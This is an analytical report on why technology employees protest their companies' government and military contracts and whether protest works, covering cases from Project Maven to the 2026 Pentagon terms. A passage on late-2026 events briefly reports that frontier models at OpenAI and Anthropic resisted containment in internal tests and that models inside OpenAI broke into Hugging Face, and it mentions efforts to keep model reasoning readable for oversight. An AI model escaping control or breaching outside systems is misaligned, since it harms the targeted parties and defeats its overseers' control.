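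Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed Wang and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information, called this a "breach of trust", and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

The three gave their own account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that was investigating the Hugging Face breach for OpenAI, and he said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR. Balesni had been working with other laboratories on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable, so that people can check it for signs of misbehaviour, and he believed that senior people at OpenAI supported this. Wang still had access to an executive's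 mailbox that she no longer needed. She accidentally opened a sensitive email there and said she reported it within minutes.

They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to place outside auditors inside the company, to avoid making its models harder to monitor, and to set clear rules for working with outside experts. They also warned that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Outsiders can't tell whose version is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. Nothing suggests that Wang lost her job for signing the July letter, which 394 OpenAI employees eventually signed. But Balesni's work was a small, practical example of the cooperation between laboratories that the signers wanted, and his dismissal shows that such work can easily conflict with a company's secrecy rules.

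### Doubts about releasing the strongest models

By November some employees held views that went well beyond the July letter. On November 24, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many staff at the two companies no longer thought their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had struggled to contain or control them in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. The report doesn't show how many people held each view.

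Staff were also discussing whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that this would not make a model safe. That is a reasonable point, since the models that broke into Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI. Anthropic also said it might slow down or hold back, and OpenAI said its new safety requirements could delay releases.

As of early December, no open letter or petition by current employees about these doubts is known. Managers at both companies say they share some of the concern, so staff may think arguing internally will achieve more. The October dismissals at OpenAI may also have made people there more careful about organising.

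## What sets off collective protest

This table gives the timing of the nine cases. Where a case covers several companies or letters, it shows the earliest known protest about the matter in the first column.

| Case | Matter began | Became public | First collective protest | Lag | Event just before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, Google | Contract signed September 2017 | Inside Google by February 2018, in the press on March 6 | February 2018 | About five months | Staff learn of the contract |
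| JEDI bid, Microsoft | Pentagon plan announced September 2017 | Microsoft's interest known by March 2018 | October 12, 2018 | None: a year before the award | Google drops out (October 8); Microsoft describes its plans (October 9) |
| ICE cloud contract, Microsoft | By January 2018 | January 2018 | June 19, 2018 | At least five months | Family separations |
| Nimbus, Google and Amazon | Contracts signed May 2021 | April 21, 2021 | October 12, 2021 | Nearly five months | None obvious |
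| Israeli defence ministry, Microsoft | Contract signed 2021 | Main details in February and August 2025 | 2024 | About three years | War in Gaza, from October 2023 |
| Altman's dismissal, OpenAI | November 17, 2023 | Same day | November 20, 2023 | Three days | The dismissal, then Microsoft's job offer |
| Pentagon terms, Google and OpenAI | Awards in June and July 2025, new terms in January 2026 | Awards at once, terms in mid-February 2026 | February 26, 2026 | Seven to eight months after the awards | Pentagon threatens Anthropic, which refuses |
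| Classified agreement, Google | Signed April 27, 2026 | Talks reported February 23 | Late February 2026 | None: two months before signing | The same dispute |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | No contract | Anthropic calls for a way to pause, June 4, 2026 | July 28, 2026 | Not applicable | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face breach (July 21) |

These nine cases provide fewer than nine independent tests of any theory. The two protests of February 2026 arose in the same week from the same dispute, and some Google employees probably signed both texts. The Nimbus and Microsoft campaigns both grew during fighting in Gaza. OpenAI's staff were defending their chief executive, and two of the main employers supported the July 2026 letter, so neither case closely resembles a protest against a contract.

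### Learning about the work

Employees can only protest work they have heard about, so some disclosure has to come first. Disclosure is a convincing trigger only if protest follows soon afterwards, as it did over Project Maven at Google. The Maven petition was already circulating in February 2018, before the press reports of March, so news that spread inside Google was enough to trigger it. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* mistakenly places the petition after those reports, which would make journalists the trigger.

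In three other cases the information was public for months before anyone is known to have organised. Microsoft had advertised its ICE contract five months before the letter against it. Its interest in JEDI had been public for seven months, and the Israeli government had announced the Nimbus award nearly six months before employees named the project in a letter. But Microsoft employees founded No Azure for Apartheid before reporters revealed most of what the Israeli military was doing with Azure.

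Employees may not notice information even when it is public. Few engineers read another division's blog, and a description such as "cloud services for a ministry" gives them little to react to. Sum and colleagues, citing earlier research, write that engineers who build one part of a larger system feel cut off from what customers do with it. The disclosures that led to protest usually showed how a product was being used. Six days after the Associated Press reported that the Israeli military had used Microsoft's AI services to help choose targets, five Microsoft employees protested at a staff meeting.

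Even that kind of disclosure doesn't always set off mass protest. In July 2022 The Intercept showed that Google was offering face detection and object tracking to the Israeli Ministry of Defense, and no mass protest followed. Mass protest always requires disclosure, but disclosure explains the timing well only for Maven, Altman's dismissal and, in part, the protests of February 2026.

### Sudden shocks

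In the 1970s some sociologists argued that there are always plenty of unhappy people, and that protest depends on whether they can find money, time and organisation. McCarthy and Zald developed this approach, known as resource mobilisation. In *Social Movements*, they and McAdam describe it as stressing "the constancy of discontent and the variability of resources".

Edward Walsh challenged the resource mobilization approach after studying protest around Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania nuclear plant where a reactor partly melted down in 1979. He argued that discontent can change abruptly through what he called "suddenly imposed grievances". *Macromobilization*, a textbook chapter on why social movements emerge, uses the term for grievances that come from new policies or accidents rather than settled social arrangements. In *Resource Mobilization in the Case of Emergent Citizen Groups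 in Disaster*, Neal (1983) used more than 140 interviews to study 17 citizen groups in places exposed to floods, toxic waste and other hazards. He found the approach useful but agreed with Walsh that researchers should treat discontent as something that varies.

Walsh's protesters lived near a damaged reactor, whereas technology workers mostly protest over harm to other people. "Moral shock" describes their case better. The sociologist James Jasper uses the term for unexpected events or news that outrage people enough to make them act. *The Role of Threat in Collective Action* (Almeida, 2019) discusses both ideas and repeats a claim by the historical sociologist Charles Tilly that a given amount of threat tends to produce more collective action than the same amount of opportunity. This may be because, as prospect theory in psychology holds, people try harder to avoid a loss than to make an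 equal gain. If Tilly is right, employees should protest more when a customer's conduct gets worse than when their chance of success improves.

Employee protest over technology firms' contracts with immigration agencies rose and fell between 2018 and 2026. The contracts were there throughout, so they can't explain the changes, but the agencies' conduct can. Nothing about Microsoft's ICE contract is known to have changed between January and June 2018, but the government had begun separating families. Employees at Salesforce, which sold a different product to a different agency, protested within a week of Microsoft's. Protest was much quieter after 2020, although the agencies went on buying software, and it returned in January 2026 after federal agents killed two people in Minneapolis. Fear of dismissal and a weaker job market probably also helped to keep the years in between quiet.

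Shocks explain less when protest is slow to follow. The war in Gaza began in October 2023, but No Azure for Apartheid held its first known demonstration a year later. One possible reason, on Almeida's account, is that people under threat need some "resource infrastructure", such as existing groups, networks and experience of earlier campaigns. Its absence partly explains why so many grievances never lead to protest. He cites a study of the huge American marches of 2006 against a bill that would have treated undocumented immigrants more harshly. The marches tended to take place where activists had organised "immigrant freedom rides" three years earlier.

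The technology firms show a similar pattern. No Tech for Apartheid, which had existed since 2021, brought hundreds of people to Google's San Francisco offices ten weeks after the war began. Microsoft employees had no known campaign on the subject and had to build one. These are only two cases, and the demonstration at Google included many outsiders, but they support the idea that a shock sets off protest sooner where people have already organised.

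The problem with this theory is that a shock is easy to find afterwards, because wars and killings are common enough that one will precede almost any protest by a few months. The theory is worse at explaining protests without a recent shock, such as the Nimbus letter of October 2021, which came almost five months after that spring's fighting ended. In 2019, GitHub's employees protested after the company renewed a small licence, though the family separations had happened more than a year earlier.

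### Why the same anger can produce one signature or thousands

Disclosure and shock help explain why people become angry, but many angry people still do nothing. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) showed that collective action depends heavily on the order in which people are willing to act. A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must act before that person will. The model suits decisions that become safer as more people make them. His main example is rioting, because the police are less likely to catch any one person in a large crowd.

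Granovetter imagines 100 people in a square, each with a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person at 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person at 1. Those two bring in the person at 2, and the riot spreads until all 100 have joined. If the person at 1 is replaced with another person at 2, the person at 0 still breaks the window, but nobody is willing to join a single rioter, so the riot ends there.

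Granovetter also states this as an equation. Let *F*(*x*) be the share of the group whose thresholds are *x* or lower, and let *r*(*t*) be the share who have joined by time *t*. The people who will have joined by the next step are those whose thresholds are no higher than *r*(*t*), so

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*)).

The process stops where *F*(*r*) = *r*, because everyone whose threshold has been met has already joined. This happens at 100 percent participation in the first crowd and 1 percent in the second, although the two crowds differ by one person. Granovetter concludes that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes". A company with no petition may have nearly as many employees who oppose a contract as a company with a famous petition.

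His other examples include strikes. Joining a small strike is risky, so he expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds than teachers with it. An engineer whose visa depends on the job is in a similar position to an untenured teacher, while a well-known researcher with savings can go first with less risk.

The 2023 revolt at OpenAI looks like the first crowd. Microsoft's offer of jobs lowered nearly everyone's threshold at once, and the pressure to sign grew with the list. The letter of February 2026 gained signatures quickly and then slowed. More than 160 Google employees had signed by Thursday evening, and *Employees at Google and OpenAI support Anthropic’s Pentagon stand in open letter* (Silberling, 2026) reported more than 300 on Friday. After Saturday, the number of signatures took ten days to grow by another third. The growing list may have encouraged people to sign, but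 news coverage could have produced the same pattern, and most employees never signed.

Alex Turner's campaign at Google DeepMind combined a shock with a threshold effect. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner traces the campaign to killings by Homeland Security officers in January 2026, which made him what Granovetter calls an instigator, someone who acts even if no one else has. Putting a heart on his post supporting Anthropic took colleagues almost no effort or risk, but it showed him whom to ask to sign the petition to Jeff Dean.

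The model also suggests why dismissing a few activists can be so effective. If an employer removes the few people with the lowest thresholds, or raises those thresholds slightly, colleagues who would have signed tenth or hundredth don't sign, because too few others have signed before them. Closing internal forums can have a similar effect, because employees can't see how many others have joined. Google dismissed five activists in 2019 and about 50 people after the sit-ins of 2024. Later protests were smaller, but this doesn't prove that the dismissals were the cause, because Google's workforce and the job market were also changing.

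Granovetter assumed that people know their thresholds exactly and never act early or late. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, relaxed this assumption in computer simulations. Each person became more likely to act as the number of participants approached their threshold, but sometimes acted too soon or held back. A small amount of this randomness carried many protests past the gaps between people's thresholds that had stopped them in Granovetter's model.

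Macy and Evtushenko also describe a group whose members all have a strong interest in acting and would join if one other person did, but none will go first. Such a group could wait forever. With some randomness, somebody may eventually start, and this becomes more likely as the group gets larger. A protest at a company with 100,000 employees might therefore begin months after a contract without any outside event to set it off. That could be what happened with the Nimbus letter, but the simulations use artificial agents, and nobody has measured the thresholds of technology workers.

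### Why a rival's refusal might matter

A refusal like Anthropic's in February 2026 could affect employees at other firms, most simply by showing them that refusal is possible. Managers would then find it harder to convince staff that no serious supplier could turn down the government.

It also gives them a ready-made demand. A group can take weeks to agree on what to ask for, and people who dislike a contract for different reasons may never agree. The Google and OpenAI letter and the petition to Dean both adopted Anthropic's two red lines.

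A public refusal may also make signing feel safer. *Macromobilization* includes divisions among elites and support from influential allies among the conditions that encourage movements. Anthropic's refusal divided the leaders of the AI industry, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told his staff that he shared Anthropic's red lines. OpenAI employees who signed were then asking the company to keep to a position its chief executive had just taken.

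The remaining reason concerns managers' common argument that refusing a contract achieves nothing because someone else will do the work. If one company refuses to build a harmful system, and a rival will supply an equally good one with probability *p*, refusal prevents a fraction 1 − *p* of the harm on average. If *p* is 0.9, refusal prevents a tenth of the harm. If *p* is 0.5, it prevents half.

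One rival's refusal could cause such a fall if there were very few suppliers. If only two other companies can do the work, and one has an 80 percent chance of accepting it and the other a 50 percent chance, the probability that both decline is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, so *p* is 0.9. If the more willing company publicly refuses, only the other is left and *p* drops to 0.5. Employees at the original company then have much more reason to think their protest matters, and they might also think it more likely to succeed. If the rival's example doubled the chance that protest would make their own company refuse, the expected effect of protesting would be ten times as large as before.

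The effect shrinks with more suppliers. If five rivals each have an even chance of accepting, *p* is about 0.97, and it falls only to about 0.94 when one drops out. The effect of refusing doubles, but only from roughly 3 percent of the harm to 6 percent.

The real cases look more like this second example, because the Pentagon had plenty of alternatives. Microsoft's employees could point to Google's exit from JEDI, but Amazon was still the favourite to win the contract, so a refusal by Microsoft would probably have prevented very little. Fortune (2026) reported that by May 2026 OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had all agreed to terms similar to Google's, and only Anthropic had refused.

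When the February letter appeared, Anthropic's model was the only one on the Pentagon's classified systems, and xAI was the only other lab reported to have accepted the full terms. If Google and OpenAI had both held out, the government might have had to wait or use a weaker model, and either outcome could have prevented some harm. The letter's request that the two companies stand together therefore makes sense, since one company's refusal may achieve almost nothing if another is willing to replace it.

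By the same reasoning, people should have lost interest on February 27, when OpenAI accepted a deal and made a refusal by Google less useful, but about half the signatures came after that day. Some of these signers had probably only just heard of the letter. But many people also object to taking part in something they think is wrong, whoever else might do it. The Maven signers knew that Microsoft and Amazon were involved and signed anyway. The possibility that another company will do the work probably matters more in arguments with managers and undecided colleagues than in the first decision to protest.

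### Deadlines

Without a deadline, employees can put off signing a protest letter until they see who else signs. A deadline gives them all a reason to act at the same time, because waiting could mean missing the chance to influence the decision. Signatures from Google employees nearly doubled in the day before the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic. Although the deadline was for Anthropic, staff at other companies could reasonably expect the Pentagon to turn to their employers next.

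Employees seldom know the dates that apply to their own company. The JEDI letter appeared hours after bids closed, and Google's petition over the border agency came two weeks after a similar deadline in 2019. The letter asking Google to refuse classified work reached its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, on the day the company signed. The organisers may have misjudged the time they had or needed until then to find enough signers. In either case, there is little evidence that a contract's own deadline sets off protest. A publicised ultimatum is different because employees hear about it. The February letter arose from the dispute itself, though deadlines probably affected how quickly it grew.

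Microsoft's contract with the Israeli defence ministry comes up for renewal at the end of 2026, and staff have known this since at least May. If known deadlines help set off protest, protest at the company should increase as the date approaches.

### Does protest follow a rival's refusal?

In four of the nine cases, a competitor had publicly refused or given up contested work in the month before the first protest. Google announced its exit from Maven 18 days before the Microsoft letter about ICE, and it left the JEDI contest four days before the Microsoft letter about JEDI. Anthropic's refusal came just before, or at about the same time as, the two protests of February 2026.

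Four of the nine protests began within a month of a supplier publicly refusing or leaving contested government work, which is more than coincidence would normally produce. By a rough count, suppliers did this in about seven of the hundred or so months between June 2018 and July 2026. A protest that began at a random time would have had about a 7 percent chance of starting within a month of such a refusal, so fewer than one of the nine would be expected to do so. The count depends on which refusals are included, but three protests still fit the pattern if the two in February 2026 are treated as one.

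Protests and refusals cluster when the public is angry or the government is making new demands, and one event can cause both. The writers of the Microsoft letter about ICE, for example, were responding to the family separations and would very likely have written it even if Google had kept Maven. In February 2026 the Pentagon's demands led to Anthropic's refusal and also gave employees elsewhere something to oppose. HCAMag's *Tech sector rallies against Pentagon demands for AI weapons use* mentions two further circumstances, the strikes on Iran and the US ban on Anthropic's products. More than 200 people had already signed the employees' letter when the ban came, so the ban can't have prompted the letter, though it may have led more people to sign.

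The effect of a rival company's decision in 2018 is also hard to separate from the effect of its employees' protest. Google left Maven because thousands of its employees objected, and the JEDI letter praised those employees more than their managers. McAdam and colleagues argue that the momentum people sense in a movement is much of what draws them into it. Microsoft's staff may have been following Google's staff, and might have written the same letter even if Google had stayed in the contest. Anthropic's refusal is the better test, because its management made the decision and no staff petition is known to have preceded it.

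Several companies' refusals led to no comparable protest at other companies. After Google withdrew from Maven, no letter is known from Microsoft or Amazon employees against their own companies' part in it. No letter is known from Amazon employees against JEDI either, although Amazon was the favourite. When Microsoft cut off some services to the Israeli military in 2025, Google and Amazon staff could cite a direct competitor's example, but no large protest followed. No letter from xAI employees is known to have followed Anthropic's stand, although xAI had accepted everything the Pentagon wanted. The closest thing to another case of a refusal prompting protest elsewhere is the GitHub protest of 2019, which began 16 days after the software company Chef promised to leave immigration work, but GitHub had also just renewed its own licence with ICE.

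What employees asked for is stronger evidence of a rival's influence than when they asked. The Maven signers objected to all warfare technology and the DeepMind signers of 2024 to all military customers, while the petition to Dean in February 2026 asked only for limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Concern about the military had hardly shrunk in those two years or less, as the April letter against all classified work confirmed. The February signers asked for less because Anthropic had supplied the wording and because a demand a competitor had already adopted looked realistic.

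The rival-action hypothesis therefore fails as a general explanation for why protest starts long after a contract begins. Disclosure explains the Maven protest much better, shocks explain the protests over immigration contracts, and war explains most of the protest over Israel. A rival's refusal probably contributed to the JEDI letter and very probably to the protests of February 2026. Both cases also had another trigger, and in February the refusal worked partly by revealing what the Pentagon wanted. A rival's action alone is not the best explanation for any of these protests.

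### Why contracts draw little protest when companies sign them

Employees may stay silent after a contract is signed partly because they can see little to object to at that point. Much government work is routine, and Microsoft's chief executive said its ICE contract covered email and calendars. Other contracts, like the Pentagon's 2025 awards to AI laboratories, are too vague to judge. People can find it hard to organise against a use that is still hypothetical, particularly when a company can truthfully say that the work is unclassified. The most sensitive contracts are often secret or pass through another supplier, as Maven did.

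Changing attitudes must also have played a part. Reis (2025) notes in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* some evidence that large AI companies are taking on more military work with less resistance from their workers. Her evidence comes from reports outside academic journals, but it is consistent with the quiet reception of the 2025 awards, which would have caused an argument in 2018.

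The lags in the table are long partly because they are counted from the signing. Employees usually protested when something about the work changed, such as the customer's conduct, the contract's terms or what the public knew. Google and OpenAI staff, for example, protested less than two weeks after the press reported the terms they opposed. Microsoft's employees wrote their ICE letter within days of learning how many children the government had separated from their parents. If the lags are counted from these changes, only the protests over Israel were slow. Their organisers faced long contracts, customers whose use of the services was hard to see and, at Google, a real prospect of dismissal.

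A more serious difficulty is that people protested in all nine cases. Researchers who look only at protests will nearly always find a plausible trigger a few weeks earlier, but they can't tell how often the same kind of event leads to no protest. Sum and colleagues face a version of this problem because they interviewed only worker-organisers, 44 of them from 28 workplaces, whom they found partly through an activist group's Slack channel and a conference for organisers. The interviews can show what organising is like and what makes it difficult, but not why most employees never try.

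A proper test would start with a list of government contracts of similar size and age, including the many that nobody opposed, and check whether protest became more likely after a disclosure, a shock or a rival's refusal. Public award notices would make this possible, though they would leave out subcontracts and secret programmes. The test would also miss objections that stopped a project before anyone outside heard of it. Google's withdrawal from the Pentagon's drone contest in February 2026, for instance, became public only because Bloomberg obtained the records.

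## Whether protest changes company decisions

Employees got most of what they asked for in only two of the nine cases, when Google gave up Project Maven in 2018 and when OpenAI reinstated Sam Altman in 2023. The table shows a grade for each outcome and lists other causes that might have produced it without the protest.

| Case | Main demand | Outcome | Other possible causes | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
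| Project Maven, Google | Cancel the contract, never build warfare technology | Reversal at expiry, plus procedural change | Bad publicity, much of it from staff | Google is not known to have rejoined Maven, but deleted its weapons pledge in 2025 |
| JEDI bid, Microsoft | Don't bid | No change | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Immigration contracts, several companies | Cancel them | Mostly no change; reversal at Chef | At Chef, a former employee's sabotage and press coverage | Unclear at Chef |
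| Nimbus, Google and Amazon | Withdraw, cut ties with the Israeli military | No change | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Israeli military, Microsoft | End all Israeli military and government contracts | Partial change | Press evidence of mass surveillance; perhaps European law | The cut stands, as far as is known, but the recordings had already moved |
| Altman's dismissal, OpenAI | Reinstate him, replace the board | Reversal | Pressure from Microsoft and investors | Yes |
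| Pentagon terms, Google and OpenAI | Refuse mass domestic surveillance and autonomous killing | Partial change at OpenAI, no change at Google | Customers cancelling accounts | No later change to OpenAI's wording is known |
| Classified agreement, Google | Refuse all classified work | No change | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | US support for ways to slow AI development | No grade, because it asked nothing of employers | Security incidents explain OpenAI's pauses | The pauses lasted about two weeks each |

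Staff pressure was probably the main cause of both full reversals. But OpenAI's executives and largest investor supported its employees, so Maven is the only case in which staff made managers give up a contract the managers wanted to keep. Microsoft and OpenAI made their partial changes after press reports or angry customers embarrassed them, and staff pressure probably contributed but was not decisive.

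Even a lasting change may not achieve much. Other contractors took over Google's work on Maven, and the Israeli unit had apparently moved its recordings before Microsoft acted.

Two other disputes at Google in 2018 went better for employees. That August, The Intercept revealed Dragonfly, a secret project to build a censored search engine for China. About 1,400 employees signed a letter of protest, and in July 2019 Google told a Senate committee that it had ended the project. Abdalla counts this as a success for workers. Employees probably helped, but the US vice-president and human rights groups had also attacked Dragonfly, and Google's own privacy reviewers had objected to how the team obtained its search data. The other dispute led to the walkout over sexual harassment in November 2018. Within a week Google stopped forcing employees to take harassment claims to private arbitration instead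 of court, and in 2019 it ended forced arbitration for all employee disputes. The walkout very probably made this happen sooner, since more than 20,000 people took part, roughly a fifth of the company. But the concession required little sacrifice from Google, and Microsoft and Uber had already made similar ones. Google did not grant the organisers' demand for an employee representative on the board, which would have taken some control from managers.

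### A study of 43 disputes over AI

In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Yulu Pi and colleagues looked for wider patterns in 43 disputes over AI. They searched a public database of AI incidents for words such as "petition" and "strike", added cases from academic work and the news, and found 87 candidates. They kept disputes in which identifiable people made specific demands of an identifiable institution, and stopped when further cases no longer added to their categories. One author coded every case, and two others each checked half. They disagreed about 12 cases, mostly because the first coder had lacked some evidence, and settled these by discussion.

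The researchers identified five factors that affected the results:

- whether people could trace a concrete harm to a particular institution
- whether the protesters built a coalition and attracted public attention
- what giving way would cost the institution, and whether it had a workable alternative
- whether a court, regulator or other body could enforce a change
- how the protesters framed the problem, since a complaint about unfair procedure could succeed where a technical argument about the algorithm stalled

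Researchers found that strength in one factor could not make up for weakness in another. Disputes ended quickly when several factors were favourable. In 2020, for example, Stanford's hospitals used an algorithm that left most frontline resident doctors out of the first Covid-19 vaccinations. The harm was obvious, Stanford was clearly responsible, and staff could allocate the vaccine themselves, so the hospitals dropped the algorithm within days.

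The protests against Nimbus had a coalition and plenty of publicity, but Pi and colleagues call them "structurally ineffective" because of Google's contract and business interests. They add that the harms were harder to attribute because they were still anticipated. That was fair in 2021 but less so by 2024, when an Israeli commander had praised the cloud companies' contribution to the war in Gaza. By then the difficulty was connecting Nimbus to particular deaths.

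Maven fits the five factors less well. Its harms were also mostly anticipated and no court could have made Google leave, yet Google announced its exit about three months after the protest began. The low cost of letting a small contract expire probably explains this better than the other factors do. The study's entry for Maven stops in 2018, so it leaves out Google's deletion of its weapons pledge in 2025, although the study stresses that victories are often reversible.

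Microsoft's September 2025 decision, which the study does not cover, fits much better. Reporters had traced stored phone calls to one military unit, and staff, journalists and human rights groups were pressing the company. Microsoft risked little revenue, and its terms of service gave it grounds to act. The deciding complaint was also narrow, because it concerned mass surveillance, which Microsoft said it did not support, rather than the war as a whole.

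### How companies respond to activists

Research on older campaigns also suggests that publicity matters. The sociologist Brayden King studied boycotts of American companies between 1990 and 2005 and found that companies were more likely to concede when a boycott drew heavy media attention or when their reputations had already been declining. Organisers at Collective Action in Tech describe bad publicity as one of the most common tactics among white-collar technology staff and say it has had "some success". However, the Nimbus campaign received heavy coverage for years, so publicity isn't sufficient.

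Forrest Briscoe and Sean Safford studied how large American companies came to offer benefits to employees' same-sex partners after campaigns by groups of gay and lesbian staff. Other companies were more likely to follow when a company known for resisting activists adopted the benefits. Adoption by a company known for giving in had much less influence, because rivals could attribute the decision to pressure. This may partly explain why Google's exit from Maven did not spread. Google was famous for its outspoken staff, so executives at Microsoft and Amazon could see the decision as weak management rather than good judgement.

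In later work with M.K. Chin and Donald Hambrick, Briscoe found that employees were more likely to form groups for gay and lesbian staff at companies with politically liberal chief executives. If employees organise where they expect a sympathetic hearing, the technology industry's recent closeness to the Trump administration should discourage them. But both studies concern how companies treat their own staff. Managers can grant staff benefits without upsetting a customer, so the findings may not fully apply to protests over military contracts.

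### What a threat to leave is worth

In 2020, soon after the victories over Maven and forced arbitration, Belfield attributed the AI community's success to its shared culture and its bargaining power. He wrote that AI researchers attended the same conferences, published on the same free sites and had strong norms of responsibility. They had bargaining power because specialists were in short supply, with estimates of their number ranging from about 22,000 to 300,000. He also cited a small survey in which 16 percent of British workers in AI, compared with 5 percent of all tech workers, had left a company over products they thought might harm society.

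Belfield expected more people to train in AI, which would weaken employees' bargaining power unless demand for them grew as fast. He also thought newcomers might not share the established researchers' culture. He predicted that companies selling to the public would be more sensitive to public opinion than companies like Palantir. This prediction has held up fairly well, since OpenAI amended its Pentagon agreement within days of losing ChatGPT customers, while Palantir expanded its immigration work.

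Belfield was less successful in treating employees as a "veto player", someone whose agreement is necessary before anything can change. On that view, AI companies would take up military work widely only if the government, managers and staff all accepted it. But by May 2026 the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies for classified networks, although hundreds of employees had objected. Boag and colleagues had already criticised Belfield for relying on a handful of famous campaigns and lacking a convincing theory of why some fail. A shortage of talent can't explain why Google gave way in 2018 and Microsoft did not, because both companies needed the same specialists.

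A rough calculation shows how much weaker the threat of resignations has become. If 5 percent of signatories left and replacing each one cost $300,000, the bottom of the salary range that Belfield quotes for AI specialists, the Maven letter's 4,000 signatures would mean 200 departures and a cost of $60 million. That is four times what Google expected to earn from the first 18 months of the contract. The roughly 1,000 signatures against Google's classified agreement in 2026 would mean 50 departures and a cost of $15 million, while Google's 2025 Pentagon award was worth up to $200 million.

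Both assumptions are guesses, and the result depends heavily on who would leave. If each of the 50 people in 2026 cost $1.2 million to replace, the threat would be as large as in 2018, and the best AI researchers may well cost more. Much the same reasoning led Alex Turner to look for one irreplaceable person instead of a thousand signatures.

A company that gives in to protest may lose the trust of other government customers as well as the disputed contract. That is probably why GitHub kept its software licence with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement when several employees resigned over it, even though the licence may have been worth less than the cost of replacing one of them.

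### What weakened employees' leverage

Google cut about 12,000 jobs in January 2023, and other large technology companies made similar cuts. An engineer who resigned over Maven told Nolan that cost-cutting had made it harder to organise, and that companies wanted to move money into AI, which they thought might replace engineers. She added that technology workers had never been well organised because their employers had treated them well. A DeepMind researcher also told Nolan that automation was reducing headcounts, which made it harder to resist from inside.

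Google also made it harder for employees to find one another. In 2019 it told staff to avoid political arguments at work and reduced its weekly company meeting to a monthly one. It also closed many of the forums where the Maven letter had spread, so organisers such as Turner had to rely on private messages. The DeepMind researcher told Nolan that some employees did not know the April letter to Sundar Pichai existed.

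Protesting also became riskier, as the dismissals at Google and Microsoft showed. *Weaving Privacy and Power* (2022), based on interviews with 29 organisers in the technology industry, identifies retaliation by employers as one of the most common risks. Acting as a group spreads the risk that a lone whistleblower would bear alone, but a company can still single out the organisers.

Other changes made it harder for companies to give in to protest. Clauses like those in the Nimbus contract help the customer because managers who can't make a concession have no reason to negotiate with their staff over it. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic made refusing riskier for every other laboratory, and Google's managers could also point to rivals that had accepted similar wording.

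These explanations are easy to overstate, because most protests failed even before these changes took effect. In 2018 and 2019 engineers could find new jobs easily, and no known clause or government threat prevented their employers from dropping contracts, yet Microsoft, Salesforce and Amazon kept the ones their staff opposed. Google's concession over Maven in 2018 was already an exception. Abdalla writes that successes have become increasingly infrequent, partly because of retaliation and no-exit clauses, but his newspaper counts cover workers' actions, not their results.

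### Signatures in 2018 and 2026

More than 4,000 people signed the Maven letter in 2018, equal to 4.7 percent of Alphabet's workforce of about 85,000. About 1,000 signed the April 2026 letter against the classified agreement, equal to 0.5 percent of a workforce of roughly 190,000. Matching the 2018 share would have taken about 9,000 signatures.

The comparison probably exaggerates how much opinion changed. The Maven letter had been circulating for over a month before the press reported 3,100 signatures. The 2026 letter had about 600 when its organisers sent it, and Google signed the agreement that same day, so some people may have seen little point in adding their names afterwards. Employees in 2026 also had more reason to fear for their jobs, and the company had told them almost nothing about the deal.

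Opposition was more concentrated among the people who mattered most to the contract. About 5 percent of DeepMind's staff signed the 2024 letter, about the same share as signed the Maven letter across all of Google. A similar number of people in Google's AI division signed in April 2026. The division had probably grown since 2024, so the share may have been lower, but it was certainly well above 0.5 percent. Google's managers still weren't persuaded, which suggests that 5 percent is too few when a company wants a contract badly enough.

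### From protest to unions

A protest that fails may still make employees more willing to organise. In *Unlikely Organizers*, Tan, Luka and Mazo (2025) compiled a data set of activism among technology professionals. They separated social activism, such as protests over a company's products or customers, from labour activism over "bread-and-butter" issues. Using regression, they found that social activism made labour activism more likely at the same company six months to a year later.

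They attribute this to the solidarity that protest creates among participants and the conflict it causes with managers. In *Despite Crackdown on Activism, Tech Employees Are Still Picking Fights*, a New York Times article from December 2025, Emily Mazo said many people join the industry for idealistic reasons and become disillusioned when they speak up for a principle and managers respond harshly.

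The time lag makes it unlikely that labour activism caused the earlier protests, but something else could have caused both. A company that has bad managers or hires unusually political staff might see protests first and labour activism later. JS Tan also takes part in the movement, so he is not a detached observer.

Google's history fits the pattern loosely. The Alphabet Workers Union formed in January 2021, a little over a year after the 2019 dismissals. Twelve tech-worker unions formed in 2021, according to the archive's figures, published in MIT Technology Review. DeepMind staff asked for union recognition in May 2026, a week after Google signed the classified agreement.

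DeepMind's managers and the unions then held talks, which failed. On November 12 the unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the British body that settles disputes over union recognition, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a WIRED report. Google would have to respect the ballot's result. John Chadfield of the Communication Workers Union said the company had handled the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google said it had listened to supporters and opponents of the union and had acted in good faith.

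Even if the unions won recognition, they could not bargain over military customers. Recognition would mainly help with later protests, because employees who have a recognised union are harder to dismiss quietly and can contact one another without using the company's forums.

### Effects beyond the disputed contract

Protest can stop companies from seeking contracts. Nolan writes that the Maven backlash made Google wary of any project that would help the US defence industry. Google's withdrawals from JEDI and the Pentagon's drone contest may reflect that caution, but nobody can count the bids it never considered. Its caution about large military contracts had faded by December 2022, when it won a share of JEDI's replacement.

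Customers also came to distrust companies with outspoken employees, as Pentagon officials distrusted Google. Employees who oppose military work may welcome this distrust, since it makes their company a less attractive supplier. But it can lead customers to ask for tougher contract terms, as Israel did over Nimbus, and make later protests less likely to succeed.

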